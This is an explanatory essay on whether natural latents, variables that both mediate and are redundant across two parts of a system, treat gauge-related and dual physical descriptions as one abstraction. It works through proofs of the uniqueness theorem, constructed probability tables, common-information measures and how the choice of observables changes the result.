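# Do natural latents treat dual and gauge-related descriptions as one abstraction?

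## Natural latents, gauge freedom and duality

A natural latent is a variable that holds everything two parts of the world have in common and that an observer could work out from either part alone. The temperature of a gas is the standard example, since two separate samples share it and an observer can find it by measuring either one. The notion comes from mathematical work on abstraction, which replaces a detailed description with a shorter one that still supports prediction. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) prove the main result of this work, a uniqueness theorem stating that any two natural latents over the same parts determine each other.

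In both gauge freedom and duality, different descriptions make the same predictions. Gauge freedom lets physicists change a theory's variables in certain ways without changing anything measurable. A duality is an exact match between two theories that look very different. If natural latents are unique, perhaps gauge-related or dual descriptions count as one abstraction. No published work appears to have checked this, so much of the evidence has to come from small constructed examples.

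### Same predictions, different variables

Wentworth and Lorell start from a problem they trace to the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which is that two models can make exactly the same predictions while their inner workings have little in common. Quine's 1975 thesis was stronger. Johannesson (2022), in *Quine's Underdetermination Thesis*, gives it roughly as the claim that every scientific theory has a rival that fits the same evidence, logically contradicts the theory, and is not just a rewording of it. Quine left open whether this is true. The last condition matters here because disputes about gauge freedom and duality are usually about whether two descriptions are the same theory in different words.

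Wentworth and Lorell counter Quine's worry by pointing out that concepts seem to converge in practice. Babies learn a new word from a handful of examples. Neural networks appear to contain many concepts that people recognise, and engineers have had some success in merging separately trained networks. By their account, nobody previously had a guarantee of this convergence. So they imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, each with a probabilistic model of the same environment, and ask when Alice can be sure that her internal variable is a function of Bob's, whatever Bob's turns out to be.

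Alice and Bob agree about the observables, written X1, X2 and so on. They assign these variables the same joint probability distribution, and they have already settled which measured quantities belong to X1 and which to X2. The observables are usually separated from each other in space or time, though the mathematics does not require this. They need not include everything the agents could measure, and the agents may disagree about the rest. A latent, written Λ, is a variable in one agent's model that is not among the observables, and Alice's latent may look nothing like Bob's.

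### Entropy, and the gas

Wentworth and Lorell use entropy to measure how nearly one variable determines another. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits. For a variable whose values have probabilities p, it is the sum of −p log₂ p over those values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. Suppose a friend looks at the coin and tells you how it fell, but is wrong one time in ten. After the report, you give one outcome a probability of 90% and the other 10%, which leaves an entropy of about 0.47 bits. This is the conditional entropy of the coin given the report, H(coin | report). It would be 0 if the friend were always right, since the coin would then be a function of the report, and 1 bit if the friend answered at random.

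Now take a container of gas at equilibrium whose temperature you do not know, and pick out two chunks some distance apart. Let X1 be the position and velocity of every molecule in the left chunk, and X2 the same for the right chunk. Nobody could write these lists down, but Alice and Bob can still agree on their distribution. The two chunks are correlated: fast molecules on the left are a sign of a hot gas, and so of fast molecules on the right. Once you know the temperature, the correlation all but disappears, because (as Wentworth and Lorell argue) chaotic motion wipes out any finer connection between chunks that are not too close together. This is mediation. The parts are independent once the latent is known:

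P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) · P(X2 | Λ)

Temperature also meets a second condition, redundancy: each part alone determines the latent. In symbols,

H(Λ | X1) = 0 and H(Λ | X2) = 0,

or, in the approximate case, both are small. For a gas the approximation is extremely good. A cubic millimetre of air holds something like 25 million billion molecules. For N molecules, the average energy of motion gives the temperature with a relative error of about √(2/(3N)), which here comes to a millionth of a degree or two at room temperature. Either chunk will therefore give the same answer to a thousandth of a degree, unless the true value happens to sit almost exactly on a rounding boundary.

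A natural latent satisfies both mediation, which requires it to contain everything the chunks share, and redundancy, which excludes everything else. A latent can easily satisfy only one of these conditions. The complete state of the left chunk trivially satisfies mediation, because once you know it, nothing about that chunk remains to be correlated with the right one. But it fails redundancy, because you can't determine it from the right chunk. A constant, such as the number 7, trivially satisfies redundancy but fails mediation, because it explains none of the correlation.

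The literature also uses two weaker versions of these conditions. A latent satisfies weak redundancy across many parts if all the parts but one determine it, whichever one is left out. For example, if a die of unknown bias is rolled a thousand times and each roll is a part, a single roll gives very little information about the bias, but any 999 rolls give nearly the same estimate. The stochastic natural latent is an older and looser version in which each part only has to screen the latent off from the other part. Once you know X1, learning X2 tells you nothing more about Λ, and vice versa. Such a latent may contain irrelevant noise. Temperature together with the result of a private coin toss would qualify, although no chunk of gas reveals how the coin fell. "Natural latent" without an adjective means the deterministic kind, for which the entropy formula defines redundancy.

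Alice may record the temperature in Celsius and Bob in Fahrenheit. Their latents are isomorphic, which means that each is a function of the other with probability 1. The same is true for a gas whose pressure and density can also vary, if one agent tracks pressure and temperature and the other tracks temperature and the number of molecules per litre. Either pair can be calculated from the other using the ideal gas law, so the two agents have the same information. Under the uniqueness theorem, natural latents can differ only by such an isomorphism.

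This idea predates the 2025 paper. In a comment on McDougall's *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021), a LessWrong post, a reader suggested that an abstraction in Wentworth's sense is "unique up to isomorphism" because it is a summary statistic that captures the information noise does not wipe out. On this view, different minds learn different pieces of that one abstraction, depending on what they can sense or care about. The argument is incomplete because a summary can capture everything relevant and still carry extra information, and two summaries with different extras are not functions of each other. The argument also needs redundancy, which rules out these extras.

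### Gauge freedom

If you connect a 9-volt battery across a 3-ohm resistor, the current is 3 amperes whether you label the terminals 0 and 9 volts or 100 and 109. The current depends only on the voltage difference between the terminals, which is also all a voltmeter measures. Adding the same constant to every voltage therefore changes only the description.

Electromagnetism allows much more of this. Physicists usually calculate the electric field E and the magnetic field B from two potentials, a number V and a vector A at each point of space and time:

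E = −∇V − ∂A/∂t and B = ∇ × A.

Choose any smooth function χ of place and time, add its slope ∇χ to A, and subtract its rate of change ∂χ/∂t from V. In the formula for E the two alterations cancel. In the formula for B the alteration drops out, since the curl of a slope is always zero. Both fields are exactly what they were, even though the potentials may have changed by a different amount at every point. (The battery is the special case χ = −ct, which adds the constant c to V everywhere and leaves A alone.)

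A change like this is a gauge transformation, which changes a theory's variables, possibly differently at each place, without altering any measurable quantity. The potential at a point is gauge-variant, meaning that a gauge transformation changes it. The difference in V between two points is also gauge-variant under the wider transformations. The fields are gauge-invariant. The descriptions that gauge transformations turn into one another form an orbit, and fixing a gauge means picking one member of the orbit by convention, as electricians do when they set the earth's potential to zero.

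*Comparing Dualities and Gauge Symmetries* (De Haro, Teh and Butterfield, 2016) distinguishes two senses of "gauge". In the first, a formulation is redundant because it has more variables than the system has degrees of freedom. In the second, a symmetry acts differently at different points. The definition above uses the first sense. Many symmetries are gauge in both senses, but some that vary from point to point change the state of a system relative to its surroundings. The battery is a rough illustration. Adding 100 volts to every label in the circuit and to the earth changes nothing physical, but if the circuit alone is raised by 100 volts, someone who stands on the ground and touches it will notice. Whether a shift changes only the description can therefore depend on how much of the world the observables include.

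### Duality

De Haro and colleagues take a theory to consist of a set of states, a set of quantities and a dynamics, the rule by which states change over time. Every quantity has a value in every state (in quantum physics, an expected value). A duality pairs the states and quantities of one theory with those of another so that paired quantities have equal values in paired states. It must also preserve the dynamics, so that letting a system evolve and then translating the result gives the same result as translating first and letting the counterpart evolve. *A Schema for Duality, Illustrated by Bosonization* (2017) gives the same two conditions and notes that a duality from a theory to itself is a symmetry. Physicists call the explicit rules for turning one theory's quantities into the other's the dictionary.

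A toy example, not taken from De Haro and colleagues, shows the pattern. A row of five spins, each pointing up or down, can be described by listing their directions: up, up, down, down, down. It can also be described by listing whether each neighbouring pair agrees: agree, disagree, agree, agree. The second list is nearly a complete description, but flipping all five spins leaves it unchanged. If you also know the direction of the first spin, you can rebuild the row by keeping the direction at every "agree" and reversing it at every "disagree". Any rule for how the spins change over time then becomes a rule for how the first spin and the list change.

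The two descriptions differ in how they represent energy and local changes. Suppose that each disagreeing pair adds a fixed amount of energy. The energy then depends on interactions between neighbouring spins, whereas the entries in the agreement list contribute separately, without interacting. A small change in one place in the list can also change many spins. For example, changing the second entry from "disagree" to "agree" flips every spin from the third onwards.

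This example also involves a gauge question. If instruments can measure only whether spins agree, and not which way they point, then flipping every spin just redescribes the same state, and the list of agreements loses no information. But if someone can measure the direction of even one spin, the list omits a real fact.

Dualities in string theory are far more striking than this one. In T-duality, a rolled-up dimension of space has radius r in one formulation and 1/r in the other. In gauge/gravity duality, even the number of dimensions differs. De Haro and colleagues report a consensus among string theorists that at least some of these pairs are formulations of a single theory, but they grant that a reader might reasonably call the two sides contradictory. They also mention a comparison in which a duality resembles translation between two languages and gauge freedom resembles synonyms within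 one. Others want to drop the distinction. *The Heuristic Function of Duality* (2018) quotes Rickles's view that dualities "just *are*" gauge-type symmetries, and objects that he wrongly assumes dual theories are always physically equivalent.

Natural latents will not settle that dispute, because the theorem applies only after Alice and Bob have agreed on the observables. Given those observables, natural latents provide a definite answer to the narrower question of what the two descriptions share.

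### Three senses of "absorb"

Uniqueness could absorb the difference between two descriptions in three senses, and each needs its own test, in the order given here.

Two descriptions are one abstraction in the strongest sense when they yield the same latent. Alice and Bob apply the two conditions to the same parts and get isomorphic variables, such as temperature in Celsius and in Fahrenheit. The theorem covers this case, but it does not apply if the parts have no natural latent or if Alice and Bob divide the observables into different parts.

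A weaker claim is that a translation exists, meaning that some function takes one description to the other. The row of spins and the list of agreements with the first spin attached are translatable in this sense, whether or not any two parts of the row have a natural latent. A translation can also run in only one direction. If Bob mediates between the chunks of gas by remembering every molecule in the left one, Alice's temperature is a function of what he remembers, but she can't reconstruct the molecules from her temperature.

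Last, conditional entropy doesn't measure how much effort a translation takes, so an agent may be unable to carry it out. The product of two large primes determines the primes, so their conditional entropy given the product is zero, but finding them may still be out of reach. Wentworth and Lorell claim translatability only "in principle", and the agents must still do the hard work of discovering which words refer to which natural latents. Physicists value dualities partly because a problem can be much harder on one side than on the other. De Haro and colleagues note that in gauge/gravity duality, problems that are very hard in the boundary theory become easier in the theory with the extra dimension.

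## Finding the shared latent and proving it unique

The uniqueness theorem assumes that Alice and Bob agree on P(X1, X2), that Alice's latent Λᴬ mediates in her model, and that Bob's latent Λᴮ mediates in his. The models don't have to match in any other way.

Alice's and Bob's latents belong to different models, so it isn't obvious what it means for one to be a function of the other. If X1 determines Alice's latent, as redundancy requires, then some rule f1 computes it from X1, and Bob can apply that rule in his own model. Alice's latent is a function of Bob's if Λᴮ determines f1(X1) in Bob's model.

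The proofs below assume that every variable has finitely many possible values, and they ignore values with probability zero.

### A mediator determines every redundant variable

The central result is that if a latent Λ mediates between the parts, and each part on its own determines a variable Λ′, then Λ determines Λ′. Wentworth and Lorell picture Λ as a pipe that information must pass through to get from one part to the other, so anything present in full on both sides must have gone through it.

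In the exact case, the proof takes four steps:

1. Each part determines Λ′, so there are functions f1 and f2 with Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2), with probability 1.
2. Fix a value λ of the mediator. Given λ, the parts X1 and X2 are independent, so f1(X1) and f2(X2) are independent as well.
3. Pick any value v, and let q be the probability that Λ′ = v given λ. Since f1(X1) and f2(X2) always agree, q is also the probability that both of them equal v. By independence, that probability is q × q.
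4. The equation q = q² has only the solutions 0 and 1. The probabilities of the different values v add up to 1, so exactly one value has probability 1. Knowing λ is therefore enough to know Λ′, and H(Λ′ | Λ) = 0.

Suppose instead that Λ′ has two values and that, after learning λ, you still gave one of them a probability of 70%. The two parts would then give values of Λ′ independently, like two flips of the same biased coin, and those values would differ 42% of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3), but in fact they never differ.

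An earlier blog post, *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents*, proves the same result with diagrams whose arrows show how a distribution factors. Mediation is a diagram with arrows from Λ to X1 and X2. The post's "Dangly Bit Lemma" says that if one variable determines another, adding an arrow from the first to a copy of the second keeps the diagram valid. Since X1 and X2 each determine Λ′, we can add a copy of Λ′ to each and then drop X1 and X2, which leaves an arrow from Λ to each copy. The copies are therefore independent given Λ, but they are the same variable, so Λ must determine Λ′. The diagrams are useful mainly because they also let us track errors when the conditions hold only approximately.

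With more than two parts, the argument still works, because it only ever uses two of them.

### The smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable

A natural latent is both a mediator and a redundant variable, so the theorem applies to it in both roles. Because it is redundant, every other mediator determines it. This makes it the smallest mediator, since any latent that fully explains the connection between the parts must contain at least as much information. Because it also mediates, it determines every other redundant variable, which makes it the largest redundant variable.

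The gas shows both properties, if we treat the temperature as exact. Wentworth and Lorell consider a bit that records whether the gas is above 50°C. Either chunk determines this bit, and so does the temperature. The complete state of one chunk mediates between the two chunks and also determines the temperature.

Suppose that Alice and Bob each have a natural latent over the same parts. Alice's latent mediates between the parts and Bob's is redundant, so hers determines his. His also determines hers, by the same argument with the roles swapped. The two latents are therefore isomorphic, or as *Why Care About Natural Latents?* puts it, "each encodes the other".

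### Why Alice needs a natural latent

Wentworth and Lorell show that no weaker condition would give Alice the same guarantee. Suppose that Alice's latent mediates, and that she wants it to be a function of Bob's latent whichever mediator Bob uses. Bob could use X1 itself, which trivially mediates, as the complete state of one chunk of gas does, so X1 must determine Alice's latent. He could also use X2, so X2 must determine it too. These are the two redundancy conditions, so Alice's latent is natural.

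Wentworth and Lorell call the combined result "Guaranteed Translatability". Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observables and each use a mediating latent. Alice can then guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's if and only if hers is natural. The guarantee has to hold for every mediating latent Bob could choose. If Alice's latent is a function of the one Bob uses, but not of every one he could choose, it need not be natural.

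The proof also relies on the assumption that Alice's own latent mediates. Without it, she could choose a constant, which is a function of anything Bob might use but does not mediate. Wentworth and Lorell state this assumption in their text, but commenters noticed that it was missing from the diagram summarising the theorem.

### Finding the latent in a table

None of this shows that a natural latent exists. For parts with finitely many values, the following procedure either finds one or rules it out:

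1. Draw a table with a row for each value of X1 and a column for each value of X2, and mark every cell that has a positive probability.
2. Join any two marked cells that share a row or a column. The marked cells now fall into one or more connected blocks.
3. Give each block a label.
4. Check whether X1 and X2 are independent inside each block. This is the case when every row of the block is a multiple of every other row.

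The block label is a natural latent if every block passes; otherwise, no natural latent exists. *An Elementary Completeness Proof for Secure Two-Party Computation Primitives* (Wang, Ishwar and Rane, 2014) uses the same construction, drawn as a network linking values of X1 to values of X2.

The procedure works because any redundant variable takes the same value on every marked cell in a block. Let Λ′ be such a variable, with Λ′ = f1(X1) = f2(X2). Two marked cells in the same row share X1, and two in the same column share X2, so in either case they have the same Λ′. Row and column steps like these connect all the marked cells in a block, so Λ′ is constant across the block and the block label determines it. The label is itself redundant, since every row and every column belongs to a single block. It is therefore the largest redundant variable, and a table always has one.

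Any natural latent must be isomorphic to this label. The label determines the latent because the latent is redundant, and the latent determines the label because the latent mediates. Step 4 checks the only remaining condition, that the label mediates.

Here is a constructed example. A machine prints two tickets, each with a number from 1 to 4. X1 is the number on the left ticket and X2 the number on the right, and Alice and Bob agree on these probabilities:

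| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X1 = 1** | 10% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| **X1 = 2** | 0 | 5% | 0 | 15% |
| **X1 = 3** | 20% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| **X1 = 4** | 0 | 5% | 0 | 15% |

The cell (1, 1) joins (1, 3) along its row and (3, 1) down its column, and both of those join (3, 3). No marked cell pairs an odd number with an even one, so these four cells form a complete block. The other four marked cells form a second block. The label records whether the numbers are odd or even, and you can read it off either ticket.

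Both blocks pass the check. In the odd block, which has a total probability of 60%, the row for 3 is twice the row for 1. In the even block, the two rows are identical. So once you know whether the numbers are odd or even, the left ticket doesn't help you guess the number on the right ticket. Parity is therefore a natural latent, and any other natural latent over these two tickets is parity with its values relabeled.

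### A table with no natural latent

Now change only the odd block:

| | X2 = 1 | X2 = 2 | X2 = 3 | X2 = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **X1 = 1** | 20% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| **X1 = 2** | 0 | 5% | 0 | 15% |
| **X1 = 3** | 10% | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| **X1 = 4** | 0 | 5% | 0 | 15% |

The blocks are the same as before, so parity is still the largest variable you can read off either ticket. But when the numbers are odd, they match two times out of three, and parity doesn't explain why. Parity therefore no longer mediates, so this table has no natural latent.

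The uniqueness theorem therefore has nothing to apply to, and Alice and Bob can end up with latents that they can't translate between. Suppose Alice's latent is the left number when the numbers are odd, and the word "even" otherwise. Bob does the same with the right number. Both latents mediate, because in the odd block each one fixes one of the numbers, and in the even block the numbers are independent. Alice and Bob also agree on every probability in the table. Yet if Alice's latent is 1, Bob's could be 1 or 3. On average, Alice's latent leaves about 0.55 bits of uncertainty about Bob's, because 60% of the time Bob's has two possible values, with odds of two to one. The theorem guarantees only that both latents determine parity.

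These latents are reasonable choices. Wang and colleagues "remove redundancy" (in the everyday sense of useless detail) from X1 by merging any values that lead to the same predictions about X2. In the first table, the method merges 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, which leaves parity. In the second, it merges only 2 with 4, which leaves Alice's latent, and applying it to X2 leaves Bob's. Wang and colleagues also prove that a natural latent exists exactly when X2 determines the merged version of X1, which provides a second test for natural latents.

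The odd block in the second table has the same proportions as two flips of a coin of unknown bias, when every bias is equally likely beforehand. The flips match two times out of three. Wentworth and Lorell use two such flips as an example of parts without a natural latent, even to a good approximation. The bias mediates between the flips, but one flip is far too little data to find it. The block procedure also shows that the flips have no exact natural latent. All four combinations of heads and tails are possible, so there is only one block, and the flips are not independent inside it.

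The same reasoning applies to any table without zeros. All the cells belong to one block, so the only redundant variables are constants, and a constant mediates only if X1 and X2 are independent. An exact natural latent can therefore be non-constant only if some combinations of X1 and X2 are impossible.

### Common information

Since the 1970s, information theorists have studied what two variables share, and their results cover much of the exact case. The theorists compare three quantities, all measured in bits.

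The mutual information I(X1; X2) is the average amount by which learning one part reduces your uncertainty about the other. It measures how much the parts share, but there may be no variable that carries exactly that amount.

The Gács–Körner common information is the entropy of the largest variable that each part determines. *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) expresses it as the maximum of H(f(X1)) over all pairs of functions f and g for which f(X1) = g(X2) with probability 1. By the argument above, this is the entropy of the block label.

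Wyner's common information starts from the other condition, mediation. It is the smallest value of I(W; X1, X2) over all variables W that mediate between X1 and X2. This is the least information about the parts that a variable must carry to fully explain their correlation.

The Gács–Körner quantity is never greater than the mutual information, and Wyner's is never less. For the two ticket tables, and for a fair bit with a copy that is wrong 10% of the time, the values are:

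| | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| First ticket table | 0.971 | 0.971 | 0.971 |
| Second ticket table | 0.971 | 1.020 | 1.229 |
| Fair bit and noisy copy | 0 | 0.531 | 0.873 |

The last row comes from a LessWrong post, *two classical answers to what do two variables share*. In that example, the simplest mediator is a hidden fair bit. The two visible bits copy it independently, and each is wrong about 5.3% of the time. The ticket rows are new calculations. Parity splits the probability 60 to 40, so its entropy is 0.971 bits. In the second table, the odd block adds 60% of 0.082 bits to the mutual information. Wyner's formula for binary variables gives 0.430 bits for the same block, and 60% of that is 0.258 bits.

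All three quantities coincide exactly when there is a natural latent. It is easy to see why for the first two. Each part determines the block label B, so the mutual information splits into what the label carries and what is left over inside the blocks:

I(X1; X2) = H(B) + I(X1; X2 | B).

The leftover term is zero exactly when B mediates. Wang and colleagues list equality with Wyner's quantity as another equivalent condition. *Privacy-Utility Tradeoffs under Constrained Data Release Mechanisms* (2017) credits both equalities to a 1974 paper by Ahlswede and Körner. The LessWrong post draws the connection to natural latents.

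Other parts of the theory appeared under different names. *Some new insights into information decomposition in complex systems* (2015) defines a "common core" Q that "perfectly resolves" two variables if I(X1; X2 | Q) = 0, which is mediation, and H(Q | X1) = H(Q | X2) = 0, which is redundancy. *Distributions Attaining Secret Key at a Rate of the Conditional Mutual Information* (2015) notes that the largest common function of two variables is unique up to relabelling. Wentworth and Lorell mainly add the question about two agents, with its guarantee and converse, and a treatment of approximation.

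Wang and colleagues' work also gives the conditions a practical meaning. Suppose that two people want to draw a pair of random numbers with a given joint distribution, one number each, using only ordinary messages. Neither should learn more about the other's number than their own number already reveals. With the first ticket table, one of them can pick "odd" or "even" with odds of 60 to 40 and announce it, and then each privately draws a number of that parity. Mediation lets them draw separately after the announcement. Redundancy ensures that the announcement tells neither person anything extra, because each person's own number would have revealed the parity. For the second table, no such protocol exists. Wang and colleagues report that messages alone are enough only when Wyner's common information equals the mutual information, that is, when a natural latent exists.

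Even slight noise can break the exact conditions. If the machine occasionally misprinted a ticket, so that every pair of numbers became possible, the two blocks would merge into one and the Gács–Körner common information would drop to zero. In the LessWrong post's example, X2 is a copy of a fair bit, except that 1% of the time an independent fair bit replaces it. The mutual information falls only from 1 bit to 0.955, but the Gács–Körner common information falls from 1 bit to 0. Most realistic uses of natural latents therefore depend on approximation.

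### Deterministic and stochastic natural latents

Both versions of the definition require mediation. Where the deterministic version also requires H(Λ | Xi) = 0 for each part, the stochastic version requires only

I(Λ; X2 | X1) = 0 and I(Λ; X1 | X2) = 0.

In other words, each part screens the latent off from the other.

In the first ticket table, suppose Alice's latent is parity together with the result of a private coin toss. It mediates and passes the stochastic test because the coin is independent of the tickets. It fails the deterministic test because X1 gives no information about the coin, so H(Λ | X1) is 1 bit rather than 0.

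Stochastic natural latents need not be unique up to isomorphism. If Bob also adds a toss of his own coin to parity, then both agents have stochastic natural latents over the same parts. But neither latent is a function of the other, since each leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the other agent's coin.

What the two latents say about the tickets is still the same, and Wentworth and Lorell give a way to extract it. They replace each value of the latent with the distribution over the observables that it implies:

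Λ* = the function that assigns to each x the probability P(X = x | Λ).

Alice's "odd, heads" and "odd, tails" imply the same distribution over tickets, so they merge into one value. The resulting "standard form" of her latent omits the coin and keeps parity. Bob's latent reduces to parity in the same way.

In the older version, Wentworth and Lorell also had to assume that Alice's and Bob's latents are independent of each other given the observables. A stochastic latent isn't a function of the observables, so the two models together don't determine how the latents are related. Without this assumption, Alice's extra bit could, for example, record whether Bob's coin toss matches some feature of the tickets. The deterministic version doesn't need the assumption, because the observables already determine the redundant latent.

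In the exact case, a table has a stochastic natural latent exactly when it has a deterministic one. Suppose that Λ is a stochastic natural latent. For any possible pair of values, Λ has the same probabilities given the left value, the right value or both. Moving along rows and columns as before shows that these probabilities are the same across a whole block. The parts can therefore affect Λ only through the block label, so within a block, learning Λ doesn't change the distribution of X1 and X2. The parts are independent given Λ, and Λ determines the label because Λ mediates and the label is redundant. The parts must therefore also be independent inside each block, which makes the label a deterministic natural latent. Wang and colleagues' list of equivalent conditions includes this one. It is harder to determine whether the same holds approximately.

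Even with added noise, a stochastic natural latent has a fixed amount of information about the parts. *approximate natural latents have exact prices*, a follow-up to the LessWrong post on common information, derives an identity relating a latent's errors to the information it carries. When all the errors are zero, the identity reduces to I(Λ; X1, X2) = I(X1; X2). Alice's parity-and-coin latent has an entropy of 1.971 bits, but only 0.971 bits are about the tickets.

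### What the isomorphism preserves

When the observables determine a latent, each value of the latent corresponds to a group of their possible values. Two such latents are isomorphic exactly when they produce the same groups. In the first ticket table, every natural latent puts the four odd pairs in one group and the four even pairs in the other. Any two of these latents therefore have the same group probabilities and the same entropy, and learning the value of either one leads to the same predictions about the tickets.

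The labels can be anything. Alice may write "odd" and "even" while Bob writes 0 and 1, or 1 and 0. The probabilities don't determine the choice, so Alice and Bob still have to find out which of his symbols corresponds to which of hers.

An isomorphism need not preserve distances either. Celsius and Fahrenheit are unusual in that equal steps on one scale are equal steps on the other. Suppose a third agent rounds the Celsius temperature to the nearest degree and replaces each degree with a randomly assigned code number, so that 20°C becomes 71, 21°C becomes 4 and 22°C becomes 58. The code is isomorphic to the rounded temperature, but the codes for 20°C and 21°C are far apart, the average of two codes has no physical meaning, and you can't tell from the codes alone which of two gases is hotter.

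Agents with isomorphic latents can also disagree about dynamics. The theorem uses only the joint distribution of X1 and X2. If those are the tickets from a single print run, it doesn't constrain what the agents believe about the next run. Alice may expect the parity to stay the same while Bob expects it to switch, and their latents for this pair would still be isomorphic. A duality has to match the dynamics too, so isomorphic latents are not enough to establish one.

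The agents may even disagree about what causes what. Suppose Alice believes the machine first chooses a parity and then prints each ticket separately, while Bob believes it prints the left ticket, reads its parity, and prints a right ticket to match. Both accounts can produce exactly the probabilities in the first table, and parity is the natural latent in both. But if someone changes the left ticket from 3 to 4 before the right one prints, Alice expects an odd number on the right and Bob expects an even one.

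## Fixing the observables and dividing them into parts

Before testing whether two descriptions share a natural latent, you have to decide which quantities count as observables and how to divide them between X1 and X2. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob already agree on this division, but don't explain how to choose it. Some changes of variables don't affect the result, but others can create or destroy a natural latent.

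### Relabelling inside a part

Suppose Alice records the position of every molecule in the left chunk of gas, while Bob records the chunk's centre of mass and how far each molecule is from it. Each of them can work out the other's record of the left chunk without looking at the right one. If the same is true for the right chunk, we can write Bob's records as

Y1 = g1(X1) and Y2 = g2(X2),

where g1 and g2 are invertible functions. They may be completely different functions, as long as neither depends on the other part.

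A latent Λ is then natural over X1 and X2 exactly when it is natural over Y1 and Y2. The proof checks the two conditions in turn:

1. X1 and Y1 determine each other, so knowing one is the same as knowing the other. Therefore H(Λ | Y1) = H(Λ | X1), and likewise for the second part. Redundancy holds for one pair exactly when it holds for the other.
2. Let y1 = g1(x1) and y2 = g2(x2). Bob sees y1 exactly when Alice sees x1, so P(y1, y2 | Λ) = P(x1, x2 | Λ). If the right-hand side splits into P(x1 | Λ) · P(x2 | Λ), then the left-hand side splits into P(y1 | Λ) · P(y2 | Λ), and the reverse holds too. This is mediation.

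Relabelling inside a part only renames and reorders the rows and columns of a probability table, so the blocks stay the same. Approximate natural latents also keep the same errors, because the errors depend only on the probabilities.

The proof fails if an instrument merges several values into one reading. The second ticket table above had no natural latent, because odd numbers matched more often than parity could explain. But if Alice's and Bob's instruments report only whether each ticket is odd or even, the two readings always match, and parity becomes a natural latent.

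Merging values can also destroy a natural latent, such as parity in the first ticket table. Suppose the instruments report only "low" for 1 or 2 and "high" for 3 or 4. Each ticket is low 40% of the time, so both would be low 16% of the time if they were independent, but both are actually low 15% of the time. Since the readings are not independent and all four combinations of low and high are possible, no natural latent exists. Two agents looking at the same tickets can therefore have different observables.

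### Relabelling across parts

The natural latent can change when a new variable combines information from both parts. As a constructed example, let s1 be a fair bit in the left part and s2 an exact copy of it in the right part. Either part determines the bit, and the parts are otherwise independent, so the bit is a natural latent with an entropy of 1 bit.

Now define two new variables:

t1 = s1 and t2 = s1 XOR s2.

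XOR ("exclusive or") gives 0 when two bits are equal and 1 when they differ. No information is lost, because you can recover s2 as t1 XOR t2. But s1 and s2 are always equal, so t2 is always 0. The two new variables are therefore independent, and their only natural latent is a constant.

The result doesn't depend on the copy being perfect. Suppose s2 differs from s1 1% of the time, whichever value s1 has:

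| s1, s2 | t1, t2 | Perfect copy | 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 50% | 49.5% |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0 | 0.5% |
| 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 50% | 49.5% |

With the errors, s1 and s2 share about 0.92 bits of mutual information. They no longer have an exact natural latent, but s1 is a good approximate one. It mediates exactly, and s2 leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. The new variables, t1 and t2, have no mutual information, because the probability that t2 is 1 is 1% whether t1 is 0 or 1. A constant is therefore an exact natural latent for them.

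If Alice uses the s variables and Bob uses the t variables, they agree about the probability of every state of the world, and each can translate any complete state into the other's variables. But Alice finds a latent with about 1 bit of information, and Bob finds an empty one. Both are correct, and their results are consistent with the uniqueness theorem, which applies only to latents over the same two parts.

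The map can also create a shared latent where none existed. If the left part is a fair coin and the right part's state is certain, the two parts share no information. The reverse map turns them into two variables that always match.

The same thing happens with variables that physicists use. Suppose two particles on a line are described by their centre of mass u and their separation v. u is equally likely to lie between 1 and 2 metres to the right of the origin or the same distance to the left, and v lies anywhere between −1 and 1 metre, independently of u. The pair (u, v) has only a constant natural latent. The particles' own positions are x1 = u + v/2 and x2 = u − v/2, so both particles are always on the same side of the origin. Either position alone determines that side, so the side is a redundant variable worth 1 bit. It doesn't fully mediate between the positions, because the particles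 are also never more than 1 metre apart.

### Grouping the same variables differently

Alice and Bob can also get different latents from the same variables by grouping them differently. One of Wentworth and Lorell's examples divides a system by time, using a Markov chain, in which the next state depends only on the present one. If one component of the state almost certainly stays fixed over a long stretch while the rest becomes thoroughly mixed, that component is an approximate natural latent between the first and last states.

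Now imagine two sealed, perfectly insulated boxes of gas with unrelated temperatures. Alice and Bob examine each box now and again much later, which gives them four observables. If we treat each temperature as exact and assume that nothing else about a gas lasts, the natural latent depends on the grouping:

| X1 | X2 | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| Both boxes now | Both boxes later | Both temperatures |
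| Left box, now and later | Right box, now and later | A constant |
| Left box now | The other three observables | The left temperature |

All three divisions are reasonable. The first is useful for predicting the future of the boxes, and the second for finding out whether the boxes are connected. Even if two agents agree on every measurement, they still have to specify which question they are asking.

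Grouping also affects how well an approximation works. For a thousand rolls of a biased die, Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds are poor if every roll counts as a separate part, because the bounds grow with the number of parts. They recommend treating the first 500 rolls as one part and the last 500 as the other. This leaves only two parts, and each gives a good estimate of the bias.

### Does locality settle the division?

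In 2023, critics of earlier versions of the theory pointed out that every proposed definition of a natural abstraction started from a chosen set of variables, and that a simple rotation of the axes could remove all the redundant information. Their example was two particles, which can be described by their positions or by their centre of mass and separation. Physicists use both descriptions, and the critics saw no theory that would identify the right one.

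Wentworth replied that the local and causal structure of the universe gives a strongly preferred way to divide it into parts. He argued that it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five distant patches of spacetime, and that an agent's senses won't normally mix them either. Agents can still represent each patch however they like, but in his view this freedom doesn't matter for natural abstraction.

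The proof about relabelling inside a part supports the second half of this reply for two fixed parts, but the first half needs more work. One critic answered that the centre of mass and the distances from it are still a very reasonable description of a large number of particles, even though the centre of mass involves every particle. He added that many small, overlapping local changes can combine into one that involves many variables.

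The five-spin row from the introduction shows how this happens. Each step in rebuilding the row from the list of agreements uses only a spin and its neighbour, but the fifth spin ends up depending on the first spin and all four entries in the list.

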